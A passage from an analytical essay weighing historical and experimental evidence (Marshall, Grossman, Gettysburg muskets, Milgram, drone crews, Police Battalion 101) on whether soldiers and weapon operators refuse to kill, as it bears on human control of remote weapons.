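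Fire discipline could make a good company look bad by Marshall's measure. Suppose a platoon of thirty lets a German patrol come within fifty metres, and then a machine-gun crew and four riflemen destroy it in ten seconds. Most of the platoon has not fired, although the ambush followed the manual and succeeded. Engen suggests that a falling rate of fire could reflect training and experience, which would reverse Marshall's reading, but he says the idea needs further study.

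The platoon in this example spared nobody. It held back in order to kill more effectively, which is not moral restraint.

### Wigram's platoons in Sicily

The best independent support for Marshall comes from Lieutenant-Colonel Lionel Wigram, a British officer who wrote four years before *Men Against Fire*. Wigram had helped develop the army's battle-drill training, and he went to Sicily in the summer of 1943 to see how infantry behaved in action. He divided a typical platoon of 22 to 24 men into three groups. Six would go anywhere and do anything. Twelve would follow a short distance behind if somebody led them well. The remaining four to six were of little or no use in a fight.

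Six men out of 22 or 24 is between 25% and 27%, close to the quarter of their men that Marshall told commanders to count on. Wigram could not have taken the number from Marshall, and he had no evident reason to insult his own army. His figures are some evidence that a minority did much of the dangerous work in the units he saw.

But he sorted men by their willingness to advance under fire and did not count who had used a weapon. His sample was whatever he could see and hear about during a campaign of less than six weeks. The twelve followers matter most because they came forward under good leadership, so danger and uncertainty had probably held them back. A capable sergeant would not make a man who could not bring himself to kill useful, unless the sergeant's presence also overcame his scruples, in which case an order would overcome them too.

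### Marshall's second estimate, from Korea

Marshall reported much more firing in Korea. *Commentary On Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea*, his 1951 study for the army's Operations Research Office, drew on about 50 actions between November 1950 and March 1951, when Chinese forces drove the Americans back and the Americans then recovered. Most were fights by single infantry companies or artillery batteries under exceptional stress. He estimated that "well in excess of 50 percent" of the troops who reached ground where they could exchange fire with the enemy used some weapon during an engagement. He wrote that willing participation was more than double the Second World War averages.

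Marshall was franker about this estimate than about the first. He wrote that the increase could be "felt, rather than accurately counted", and the research office's director stated in the foreword that the work was not statistical. Marshall asked for a show of hands on who had used weapons, but he admitted that men swapped weapons in the dark, that some of those involved were dead or missing, and that even the sergeants who checked ammunition afterwards could not always tell who had fired. Chambers notes that on this first visit Marshall could not reach the troops until two or three weeks after an operation.

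Marshall also estimated that in the average company, between 12% and 20% of the men fired and took some initiative, such as leading others or improving the position. Another 25% to 35% took some part in the firing. Together these groups made up 37% to 55% of the company, which is lower than his headline figure. The headline figure covers only men in a position to exchange fire, so the two may be compatible. He also wrote that usually half the squad or less did the active fighting while the rest tried "to duck trouble". Since the wartime averages were probably a guess, they are not a reliable baseline for the claim that the figure had doubled in Korea.

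The reasons for not firing are more informative than the percentages. Marshall listed typical answers. One man had seen no target and thought it best to wait for one. Another could not raise his head because so many grenades were landing. A third could not see the enemy over a rise in the ground, a fourth was helping a sergeant repair a machine gun, and a fifth had a frozen gun. A sixth saw so many Chinese that he held fire, hoping they would pass by. Marshall wrote that soldiers in the earlier war had commonly told him that they saw the enemy, did not fire and did not know why. No non-firer in Korea gave that answer, and none suggested a "deep-rooted inhibition", though Marshall allowed that a few might be covering up.

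The contrast between the wars is suspect, because the assistant who usually sat in on the wartime interviews could not recall Marshall ever asking soldiers whether they had fired. If the contrast is real, though, it weakens his theory. He had described the reluctance to kill as part of a normal man's emotional make-up, yet within six years soldiers no longer gave it as a reason for not firing. Either the army had largely trained it away or it had never been the main reason. This matters to the argument for human operators, which depends on a reluctance that survives training.

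Opportunity explained much of the variation that Marshall saw. In a daylight attack along a narrow Korean ridge, only the two or three squads at the front might be able to shoot. When the Chinese attacked a company dug in on a hilltop at night, the majority fired. Fear made men shoot more in the dark, where they felt hidden, and a company used ammunition two to four times as fast as by day. But South Korean soldiers and lost working parties sometimes wandered in front of the American lines, so men generally held their fire until they were sure that a target was hostile, which saved lives.

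Marshall credited the improvement partly to training that stressed the need to fire. He also thought it helped to have shouting along the line and sergeants standing beside a passive man until he began to shoot. The historian Kelly Jordan reassessed the case in a 2002 article. According to Chambers's summary, Jordan accepts Marshall's Korean figures but attributes them to smaller squads and more automatic weapons, not to the training reforms Marshall had inspired.

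An example with invented numbers of firers shows how that could work. If three men fire in a squad of twelve, the ratio is 25%. If the same three fire in a squad of nine, it is 33%, although nobody has become more willing to kill. If a second automatic rifle then draws in two more men, the ratio rises to 56%. American army squads did shrink from twelve men to nine between the wars. Marshall's observations also fit this account, since he found that rifle fire built up around the man with the automatic rifle. But Jordan's explanation uses Marshall's figures, so it is not an independent check on them.

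Frank Brennan, who escorted Marshall on his 1953 visit, gave Chambers a little independent testimony. Brennan had led a rifle platoon on the front line for about six weeks in 1952. He said his men on patrol fired "pretty consistently after they were told to" and needed more ammunition when they came back, but he would not give a percentage. His own carbine jammed the first time he tried to fire it. In every company where Marshall asked, at least 30% of the men who had used carbines in Korea had had one misfire in combat.

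### What Vietnam veterans remembered

Marshall later visited Vietnam and concluded that it was not unusual for close to 100% of American infantrymen to fire in an engagement. By the mid-1980s his reputation was collapsing, and in 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division, most of whom had served as riflemen or door gunners, or in similar front-line jobs. Glenn summarised the results in a 2002 magazine article on HistoryNet.

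Nine of the 258, or 3.5%, said they had never fired at the enemy. Glenn expected some men to hide their own failures, so he also asked what share of their comrades fired in any engagement. The veterans' estimates averaged about 84% for men with individual weapons such as rifles and grenade launchers, and about 90% for men on crew-served weapons, mostly machine guns. Marshall had also thought crews fired more reliably than lone riflemen, but the gap in Glenn's survey was only six points.

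The soldiers all came from one division and were answering from memory about twenty years after the war. Few soldiers can watch their comrades closely during a firefight, so 84% is an average of impressions. The survey still has two advantages over Marshall's work. Glenn asked the question explicitly, and he asked men who had spent months in combat.

He then looked into why roughly one man in six did not fire. Many had other work to do. A radio operator had messages to send, a medic had wounded to treat, and an officer who joined in the shooting stopped directing his men. A soldier at the back of a column in thick jungle might hit his own side if he fired. Patrols sent to gather intelligence let enemy troops walk past, and ambush parties did the same when badly outnumbered. In well-trained units, men under attack at night threw grenades so that muzzle flashes would not reveal where their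 machine guns were. Others had rifles that jammed or that nobody had properly taught them to use.

Of the veterans who explained why a fellow soldier had not fired, 80% gave fear as one of the causes. But they described it as temporary. A man who froze in his first firefight might start shooting before it ended, and a soldier pinned behind a log would return fire "with relish" once the enemy's attention shifted. One veteran admitted that he had been too frightened to fire in an early encounter and was still ashamed of it, while another had been so afraid that all he could do was shoot.

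Glenn found some moral restraint, though much less than Marshall had claimed. Conscientious objectors served with infantry units as medics and in other non-combatant jobs, and some went unarmed at greater risk. One veteran remembered a platoon medic who said he would not fire a weapon even if the enemy were overrunning the platoon and his friends might die, and the others respected him for it. His refusal was deliberate, open and apparently unaffected by pressure, which is what one would want from an operator who sees a wrongful attack coming. But the army had already put him in a job that did not require him to shoot, and the men around him went on firing.

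### Reasons for holding fire

Engen argues that even if Marshall had been right about the numbers, a low ratio of fire would not show why soldiers didn't fire. He divides the possible causes into deliberate and involuntary ones. Each cause implies something different about what the same soldiers would do in later fights. The last column below lists those implications, which are not part of Engen's scheme.

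| Reason for not firing | Engen's class | What to expect when the same men fight again |
|---|---|---|
| Fire discipline | Deliberate | They fire on command or when the enemy is close |
| No opportunity | Deliberate | They fire once they have a target and a clear line to it |
| "Live and let live" | Deliberate | They fire when either side attacks in earnest |
| Malingering or passive resistance | Deliberate | They avoid danger again, whatever the task |
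| Fear | Involuntary | Most fire once the fear passes |
| Battle exhaustion | Involuntary | They recover with rest or leave the line |
| Resistance to killing | Involuntary | They hold back again, even with a clear target and little danger |

"Live and let live" in the table refers to informal truces on quiet parts of a front, where each side leaves the other alone as long as the other does the same. These truces spare lives on both sides, but Engen doubts that they show an aversion to killing. Soldiers who kept them had at least as much interest in not dying for no reason, and a truce is a sensible way to stay alive when the enemy can shoot back. An operator thousands of kilometres away, whom the target cannot shoot, does not have this reason to hold fire.

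Engen's deliberate column includes lack of opportunity, although a man with no target has not made a deliberate choice. The scheme also has no clear place for conscience. Engen lists resistance to killing as involuntary because Marshall had described it as something soldiers did not know they felt. But a soldier who sees an enemy, knows he is allowed to shoot and decides that it would be wrong is refusing consciously. The closest category is passive resistance, which also covers men who were merely fed up. The case for a human operator depends mostly on conscious moral refusal, because an operator has to recognise an attack as wrong before objecting to it.

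### Why one action is not enough

Marshall questioned each group of men about a single action, so he could not tell whether the same minority fired in every fight or the firers changed. A mix of the two is also possible. Suppose that 20% of a company fires in each fight, but 30% of the men always refuse and chance determines which of the other 70% fire. The table compares this company with the two simpler ones.

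| Actions fought | Men who have never fired, if all have an equal chance | If 30% always refuse and the rest share the firing | If the same 20% always fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 32% | 80% |

All three companies look identical after one action, and after ten, only the last would justify saying that most soldiers do not shoot. The middle column is also a problem for Marshall's critics, because an ordinary-looking average could include a large group of committed refusers.

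One return visit to the same company could have shown whether Marshall had found a fixed minority of firers. If 20 men in a company of 100 fire in the first action and chance decides who fires, only about four of those 20 will fire again in the second. If the same men always fire, all 20 will. Finding the core of refusers would have taken longer, because after two actions the first two columns differ by less than two percentage points.

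Glenn's survey comes closer to such a test because it covers whole tours of duty. If 84% of riflemen fired in a typical engagement and the same 16% always abstained, about 41 of his 258 veterans should never have fired, but only nine said they never had. Shame may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to report that a comrade did not fire than to admit it oneself. But the gap also fits the veterans' accounts of fear and opportunity, in which the men who held back in one fight were usually not those who held back in the next. Even if all nine had refused on principle, they would be about one veteran in 29.

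## The theory of an inborn resistance to killing, and tests of it

Dave Grossman rebuilt Marshall's idea, which might otherwise have faded with Marshall's reputation, as a general theory of human nature. Grossman, a retired American lieutenant colonel who had taught psychology at West Point, published *On Killing* in 1995. The book has sold nearly 500,000 copies, according to The New Republic's *Professor Carnage*, and Grossman has trained tens of thousands of police officers. Quick, a company commander back from Afghanistan, noted in *Killing in Combat* that the Canadian army made Grossman's work required reading. Grossman calls his subject "killology", and McKinnie's *Combat Psychology* (2016) traces its influence on American military training.

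### A resistance that weakens with distance

Grossman holds that most people have an intense resistance to killing others, so strong that soldiers will often die before they overcome it. Marshall had attributed much of this resistance to a peaceful upbringing, but Grossman considers it biological. He argues that animals of the same species usually threaten or submit to each other and seldom fight to the death, and that frightened soldiers do something similar when they fire over the enemy's heads or only pretend to take part. He thinks about 2% of people lack the resistance.

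Grossman explains why wars still kill so many people by arguing that several things weaken the resistance, including a commander's orders, a group that shares the responsibility, and distance from the victim. In his account, killing with a knife or bayonet is hardest, shooting across a field is easier, and dropping bombs or firing artillery is easiest. He wrote that he had not found one person who refused to kill at the longest ranges.

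According to Grossman, training overcomes the remaining resistance. Armies replaced bullseyes with man-shaped targets that appear briefly, so that recruits learn to shoot before they have time to think. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen a response until it becomes almost automatic. He credits this conditioning with the rise in Marshall's ratio of fire between the Second World War and Vietnam.

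This makes Grossman's theory weak support for the argument that human operators restrain the use of weapons. A drone operator has been trained, works in a team under orders, and is far from the target. If Grossman is right, the resistance exists, but the operator is among the people least likely to feel it.

His figure of 2% apparently comes from a study of psychiatric breakdown. Grossman, in *Defeating the Enemy's Will*, cites a Second World War study by Swank and Marchand, who found that after 60 days of continuous combat, 98% of the surviving soldiers were psychiatric casualties. The few who held out tended to have aggressive, psychopathic personalities. But the study measured how long soldiers could endure combat, not how willing they were to shoot, and two months of shelling, sleeplessness and the deaths of friends could break a man who had no objection to killing.

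### The loaded muskets of Gettysburg

Apart from Marshall's figures, Grossman's most striking evidence comes from the muskets abandoned at Gettysburg. After the battle in July 1863, the Union army collected 27,574 muskets from the field. About 24,000 of them were loaded, many with several loads in the barrel.

To fire such a musket, a soldier tore open a paper cartridge, poured the powder down the barrel, rammed the bullet on top, fitted a small percussion cap and pulled the trigger. Grossman, quoted at length in *Mystery of the 27,574 muskets collected at Gettysburg* (Hely, 2025), reasons that loading took more than 95% of the time needed to load and fire, so most casualties should have dropped an empty musket. Because they did not, he concludes that most soldiers were not trying to kill. In his view, men whose muskets held several loads had kept loading as they were drilled to, but without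 firing. The sociologist Randall Collins uses the same muskets to argue that people find face-to-face violence extremely hard, but he took the figures from Grossman and so adds no independent evidence.

For years nobody who repeated the story could produce the original report. Aagaard (2016), in the forum thread *looking for primary source for the "27,574 muskets picket up at gettysburg"*, collected versions from 1865 and 1867 that gave no source. Charles Pate, who researches army ordnance records, had found the report in the National Archives, and Civil War News published his notes as *Provenance of Loaded Muskets Recovered From Gettysburg* (2017). J. Dudley, the master armourer at the Washington Arsenal, wrote the report in January 1864. His breakdown of the loaded muskets was roughly as follows.

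| Loads in the barrel | Share of the loaded muskets | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| One | A quarter | 6,000 |
| Two | Half | 12,000 |
| Three to ten | A quarter | 6,000 |

In *On Killing*, Grossman says that 12,000 of the weapons held more than one load, but the fractions in Dudley's original account give 18,000. Schaffner, another contributor to the thread, pointed out that the round fractions suggest Dudley estimated the number in each category instead of counting.

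The rest of Dudley's report weakens Grossman's interpretation because it shows that the soldiers made many different loading mistakes. Grossman asks how at least 12,000 men could have made the same mistake, and why firing was the only step they skipped. Dudley found bullets underneath the powder, as many as six bullets on a single charge, and unopened cartridges. One smoothbore held 22 balls and 62 buckshot, mixed with the powder. A soldier who rams the bullet in before the powder blocks his gun. If he does not notice, every later load will sit on top of the first, even though he pulls the trigger each time. A soldier whose barrel held five loads may therefore have tried to fire five times.

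A soldier could easily miss a misfire in the noise. A re-enactor in *Discarded rifles after Gettysburg*, a thread begun by NH Civil War Gal, describes running down a hill at Cedar Creek, joining a volley by 100 men and reloading. He then found that he had loaded twice, because the cap had fallen off on the way down and he had not noticed that his gun had failed to fire.

Bilby (2017), in *Multiple Musket Loads Revisited*, offers a mechanical cause for some of the jams. About 6,000 of the muskets contained Johnston & Dow cartridges, which soldiers loaded whole. Many of these cartridges had stuck halfway down the barrels of British-made Enfields, which were often slightly narrower than those of American Springfields. Burnt powder narrowed the barrels further, and men of the 20th Maine had trouble loading their Enfields after the first few rounds. A few double loads may have been deliberate.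 Schaffner found a military dictionary of the period that allowed two bullets on one ordinary charge in an emergency, though this would not explain two complete loads.

The heap was also a biased sample. Paddy Griffith, a British historian of Civil War tactics whom Hely quotes, thought that soldiers had thrown away many of the muskets because they no longer worked. Soldiers were more likely to keep a working musket, or pick up a comrade's, than a jammed one. Dudley also found about 1,000 with their butts broken off. Griffith therefore compared the 12,000 misloaded muskets with all the muskets in the battle and got perhaps 9%. With Dudley's 18,000, the same calculation gives about 13.5%. Both figures leave out misloaded guns that the Confederates salvaged or that soldiers kept, so the true share was higher. Griffith considered his figure a serious failure rate, but neither figure is close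 to showing that most soldiers would not shoot.

Grossman had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a man who accidentally loads twice can still fire, and the first charge will push out the second load. This is a fair answer for a musket with two loads in the right order, but not for one with the bullet under the powder or a cartridge stuck halfway down.

The best evidence on his side is an April 1864 order from General George Meade's headquarters to the Army of the Potomac, which stated a belief that some men had been "in numerous actions without ever firing their guns". Marshall made a similar claim eighty years later. The order also mentioned captured muskets filled nearly to the muzzle. Bilby notes that Gettysburg was the only important battlefield the army had held after fighting in the previous year, so Meade's staff may have inferred that some men never fired from the same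 guns found there. As a remedy, they ordered every man to load and fire under an officer's supervision and allotted ten extra rounds each, which would help soldiers who did not know how to use a musket.

Some soldiers at Gettysburg probably did load repeatedly without firing. The owner of one Springfield musket, which contained 23 loads in regular order, may well have been one of them. The musket doesn't show whether he was sparing the enemy or was too terrified to do anything except repeat his drill.

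### Engen's critique and Grossman's reply

In 2008 Engen, the historian who studied the Canadian questionnaires, attacked the theory in the *Canadian Military Journal*. He argued that natural selection favours individuals and their close relatives, so it would not produce an instinct to spare strangers for the good of the species. Lions and wolves kill their own kind, and so do chimpanzees. Jane Goodall recorded one band of chimpanzees exterminating another between 1974 and 1977. People also kill for trivial reasons. In 1995 and 1996, more than half of the American homicides with a known motive grew out of insults, jostling and similar quarrels. Engen accepted that many people are reluctant to kill, but he attributed this to ethics and upbringing. He also praised Grossman's work on the physical effects of combat and on distance.

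The animal evidence refutes Grossman's claim that other species do not kill their own members, but it does not settle what humans feel. Engen noted that the biologist Konrad Lorenz had cautioned against drawing anthropomorphic conclusions from animal research. The homicide figures are even weaker evidence against an inborn resistance, because almost all quarrels end without a death. Both an aversion to killing and the fear of prison would help to explain that.

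Engen also argued that if authority can overcome the resistance so easily and consistently, it probably does not exist. This goes too far, because a paratrooper who jumps when ordered may still be afraid of heights. But whether the resistance exists hardly matters to the argument about human operators, because it prevents no attacks if people overcome it whenever they are ordered to.

Grossman replied in the same journal in 2009 that later research and practical experience had confirmed Marshall's findings, and that they had been central to military and police training for more than half a century. Engen answered in 2011 that Marshall's defenders tended to cite the important people who had believed him. He also rejected the complaint that critics were picking on an old soldier who could no longer defend himself. In his view, the theory is popular partly because it flatters both humanists,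 who can believe that most people are good, and those who do fight, who can believe that they belong to an elite.

The success of the training is Grossman's best argument, but it does not show that the training overcame a resistance to killing. Practice on man-shaped targets that appear for a few seconds teaches soldiers to spot a person and shoot quickly, which would help even a recruit with no scruples. There is also no reliable figure from the Second World War against which to measure the improvement.

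### Stress during pretended violence

Laboratory work gives better evidence that an aversion exists. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to perform violent acts that everyone knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Other acts involved a rubber knife, a false limb and a realistic baby doll. The researchers measured the narrowing of blood vessels away from the heart, which increases under some kinds of stress.

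Some volunteers only watched the simulated violence, and others made harmless movements that took the same physical effort. Blood vessels narrowed significantly more in the volunteers who performed the simulated violence than in either comparison group, so neither exertion nor merely seeing violence can explain the difference. Cushman and colleagues also found that people with stronger physical stress reactions were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

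Since nobody was in danger, the volunteers cannot have been reacting to a victim's pain. They seem to have disliked the act itself, which psychologists distinguish from disliking its outcome. The experiment is good evidence for an aversion, but it could not show whether people are born with it or learn it. It also measured stress rather than refusal, and the volunteers whose blood vessels narrowed had pulled the trigger.

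An aversion to the act of killing may do little to restrain someone at a console. Stabbing someone looks and feels like violence, whereas approving a strike may take the same movement as closing a window on a computer. Answers to the trolley problem suggest that this difference matters. In one version, a person can save five workers by throwing a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards one other worker. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into its path. People are much less likely to approve of the push, although one person dies in either case. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* gives a leading explanation, which is that the personal act arouses stronger emotion. People may not act as they answer a hypothetical question, but if the difference carries over to real killing, the aversion would restrain someone less when clicking to approve a strike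 than when using a bayonet.

### Obedience by condition

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested whether people would stop hurting someone when told to continue. In 1961 and 1962 he told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Whenever a man in the next room gave a wrong answer, the volunteer had to press a switch that supposedly gave him an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If the volunteer objected, the experimenter told him to continue. The session ended when the volunteer refused four such prompts in a row or reached the last switch.

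Milgram varied the arrangement, usually with 40 volunteers in each version. The table gives the number who went all the way to 450 volts.

| Arrangement | Fully obedient, out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victim in another room, heard only when he pounds on the wall | 26 | 65% |
| Victim's voice audible through the wall | 25 | 62.5% |
| Victim in the same room | 16 | 40% |
| Volunteer has to force the victim's hand onto a shock plate | 12 | 30% |
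| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 | 22.5% |
| Two fellow volunteers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switch while the volunteer does another task | 37 | 92.5% |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 | 2.5% |

With groups this small, the gap between 40% and 30% could be chance, but the fall from 65% to 30% is too large for that. When volunteers could choose the voltage, almost none chose to hurt the victim badly. Many of those who obeyed sweated, trembled and protested as they pressed the switches, unwilling to harm the man but doing so because they were told to.

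Engen cited the 65% figure against Grossman as proof that an average person would kill face to face if a minor authority insisted. But that figure comes from volunteers who could not see the victim. When volunteers had to hold him down, 70% stopped before the end. This considerable restraint fits Grossman's claim about distance better than Engen's claim that the resistance may not exist.

*Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure* (2021) reproduced the contrast between free choice and orders, using imaginary victims. Participants who were free to choose took the harmful role in only 17% of the trials that offered it. Those under orders responded about 4% more slowly to harmful orders than to neutral ones. The researchers took the delay as a sign of reluctance, but in an operator it would postpone an attack by a fraction of a second.

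Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's study, so later researchers have stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out. In the United States, Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 28 of 40 volunteers were ready to continue past that point, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues found in 2017 that 72 of 80 pressed every switch up to that level. Both results suggest that obedience has not fallen sharply since the 1960s, but neither can show how many would have gone to 450 volts.

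Critics have long suspected that Milgram's volunteers saw through the deception. On his own questionnaire, about 56% said they had fully believed in the shocks, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues re-examined an unpublished analysis from his archive and found that in most versions of the experiment the firm believers gave weaker shocks than the doubters. Milgram's figures therefore probably overstate how many people would knowingly inflict such pain. But some people obey even when they believe the shocks are real. In 1972 Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students give real shocks to a puppy whose distress they could see, and 20 of 26 continued to the end. The study does not show how many would have done the same to a person.

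### Two kinds of distance

Milgram varied the volunteer's distance from the victim and from the experimenter giving the orders. Volunteers obeyed less when the victim was near or the experimenter was away. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, several volunteers gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were following instructions.

The operator of a remote weapon usually has the less favourable combination of a target who may be thousands of kilometres away and supervisors who sit in the next room, listen on the radio or watch the same video. It is hard to quietly do less than ordered when colleagues can see the screen and the system records every command. The work is also divided, so that one person may fly the aircraft, another guide the missile and a third describe what the camera shows. An analyst who only confirms that a man is carrying a rifle is in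 much the same position as the volunteers in Milgram's experiment who let someone else work the switch, 37 out of 40 of whom continued to the end.

Being close to a victim does not always stop people from killing or hurting them. German policemen shot Jewish civilians at point-blank range in 1942, and in one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 12 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum shock, which they believed was real, while holding the victim's hand down.

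Distance also has an advantage, because an operator who is not under fire can wait. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may kill a driver who does not slow down, but a drone crew can watch the car for another ten minutes. This should reduce killings out of panic and leave more time to check the facts. Such restraint would come from safety and doubt, and an automated system that faces no danger could wait just as long.

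### What drone crews report

In 2010 Philip Alston, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned that remote operators might develop a "PlayStation" mentality. Others have made similar claims about crews who aim through a screen while flying near their target. McKinnie describes an American helicopter attack in Iraq that killed a group of people, including two journalists, and attributes the crew's remorselessness to technology combined with psychological conditioning.

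Drone crews often see more of the people they kill than bomber crews or artillerymen do. They may follow a man for days and watch him eat, work and play with his children. After the strike they may keep the camera on the site to count the dead, and see relatives collect the remains. Grossman's scale, which runs from the bayonet to the bomber, has no obvious place for a killer who is far away but watching closely.

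Such watching could strengthen the aversion. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a study of dementia patients, found that people less averse to harming others also tended to have less empathy and more difficulty taking another person's perspective. Watching a man for a long time gives a crew more information to help them empathize with him and see his perspective. But a correlation among a few dozen people is weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave, and an operator who spends a week learning a man's habits is also preparing to kill him.

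The health studies found mental health problems among some drone operators, which does not fit the picture of carefree gamers, but they did not find a general breakdown. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 drone operators, the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Both studies may miss some cases, because aircrew who admit to psychological trouble risk losing permission to fly.

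Milder distress is much more common. Chappelle and colleagues also interviewed 141 analysts and officers engaged in remote combat, and about three-quarters said they had felt grief, remorse or sadness over killing, according to a 2018 account by the journalist Eyal Press. Many felt this way for a month or more. The two results are compatible, since a person can grieve for weeks without developing a disorder. Together they count against the claim that killing through a screen has little emotional effect.

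They do not show that crews hold back. People usually feel remorse over a killing after it has happened. Quick, the Canadian company commander, had befriended village elders in Kandahar province in 2007. When fighting returned to the area, his company unknowingly killed members of the elders' families. He called the operations a success militarily and a failure emotionally. His grief was real, but it came after the killings, too late to save anyone.

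Distress could still prevent some later attacks. A crew member who dreads another month of remorse may look harder for a child in the next video, ask for a delay, or leave the job. But dread could equally make an operator avoid looking closely, and a replacement may approve strikes the former crew member would have questioned. To find out which happens more often, an air force would have to record the strikes its crews declined or tried to stop, their reasons, and whether the target died anyway. Otto, Webber and Chappelle studied the health of crews, so we cannot learn this from their results.

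## Refusing an order to kill: a German police battalion in 1942 and the Chinese army in 1989

Before dawn on 13 July 1942, trucks carried Reserve Police Battalion 101 to Józefów, a village in German-occupied Poland. Most of its nearly 500 men were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg who had never fired a shot in combat. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he told them to round up the village's Jews, pick out the men fit for labour camps, and shoot the women, children, old people and sick. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to take part.

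This episode is a more direct test of moral restraint than most. The victims were unarmed, everyone could see who they were, and the commander had given permission to refuse. Fear of the enemy and doubt about the facts, which explain much of the restraint in ordinary combat, played almost no part.

### How many men refused at Józefów

One man stepped forward at once and others soon followed, according to the Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*. A captain turned angrily on the first man, but Trapp protected him. Australian Book Review reports that twelve men, about 2.4% of the battalion, accepted the offer.

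More men dropped out once the shooting had begun, and some avoided later shootings. In his history *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, Browning (2024) estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. The rest did, although almost all of them were horrified and disgusted at first.

Trapp did not punish the refusers, and his offer stayed open in practice. For small shootings, officers asked for volunteers or chose men they knew to be willing. Some officers and sergeants pressured known non-shooters, sometimes successfully, but the men knew that Trapp would not support an officer who tried to force them. Lieutenant Buchmann openly disapproved of the killings, and Trapp excused him from actions against Jews. But Buchmann once led his men to a killing when Trapp was away and the local Security Police gave the order.

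Every policeman at Józefów knew what he was being told to do, and up to a fifth objected, but the stopping rate was still roughly zero. The battalion shot between 1,300 and 1,500 people that day. If a fifth of a firing squad drops out, each remaining man has to kill 25% more people to reach the same total, and Trapp had plenty of men left. By November 1943 the battalion had helped to kill at least 83,000 Jews, by shooting them or by forcing them onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

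Evading orders in private may have done slightly more good than openly refusing them. When nobody was watching, some men did not shoot infants or people who were trying to hide. People had some chance of escaping if a policeman pretended not to see them, though other policemen who did not shoot infants on the spot still carried them to the assembly point.

### Browning and Goldhagen on why the others shot

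Browning gives particular weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre whether or not any one man took part, so a man who refused left the killing to his comrades. He risked isolation in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. Most who refused therefore said they were too weak to kill, which implied no criticism of the men who went on killing. Their motives are hard to judge, because a man who pleaded weakness may have been hiding a moral objection or may simply have been unable to stand the blood.

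Daniel Goldhagen rejected much of this account in his book *Hitler's Willing Executioners*. He and Browning debated it at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and their papers appear in *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). Goldhagen argued that a murderous antisemitism had long been common sense in Germany, so most of the killers thought the killing just and had little reluctance to overcome. He cited a battalion member who remembered so many volunteers for the firing squads that officers had to leave some behind. He also said that Browning's figure of 10 to 20% had no basis in the evidence.

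Much of the disagreement was about how far to trust what the policemen told investigators in the 1960s. Goldhagen discarded any self-excusing testimony that nothing else confirmed. Browning thought this excluded too much evidence. One policeman at first claimed to remember only a few minor deportations, then came back uninvited two days later to clear his conscience. He described deliberately missing his fourth victim at Józefów, running into the woods, vomiting, and sitting against a tree for two or three hours. He had a motive to lie, but it is hard to see why he would have returned to tell a story that placed him in a firing squad.

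Browning also looked for witnesses who had no reason to excuse the killers. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. He recalled that three of its thirteen men consistently stayed away from expeditions against Jews, and that nobody seemed to bother them about it. That is 23%, which supports Browning's estimate but does little to narrow it. With a sample of only thirteen, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 54%.

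Browning challenged Goldhagen's explanation by pointing out that the battalion included fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. A German witness placed them at every action after Józefów. Two of the Luxembourgers later published memoirs that recorded every small act of dissent they could claim, but neither mentioned refusing to shoot Jews. In January 1943, before going to the cinema as planned, members of the battalion also shot twelve to fifteen elderly Poles in reprisal for an attack on a German policeman, even though word arrived during the shooting that he was only wounded.

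Browning and Goldhagen agree that few of the men refused. Browning estimates that a fifth or less did, and Goldhagen thought even that too high. They disagree about what the majority felt. In Browning's view, most of the men felt the aversion to killing that defenders of human control rely on, but shot anyway. Goldhagen argues that this aversion did not extend to people whom the killers had learned to see as a deadly enemy.

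Goldhagen also described a case in which obeying orders would have saved lives. In the last weeks of the war, guards marched about 580 Jewish women away from the camp at Helmbrechts. On the second day an adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. By Goldhagen's count, the guards killed 275 of the women over three weeks, and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners who had set out with them.

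### Xu Qinxian's refusal and what followed

On the afternoon of 18 May 1989, leaders of the Beijing Military Region ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to send 15,000 soldiers of his 38th Group Army into the capital within two days, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Students and residents had been demonstrating in Beijing since April. When Xu asked what the "other weapons" in the order were, a superior told him heavy machine guns.

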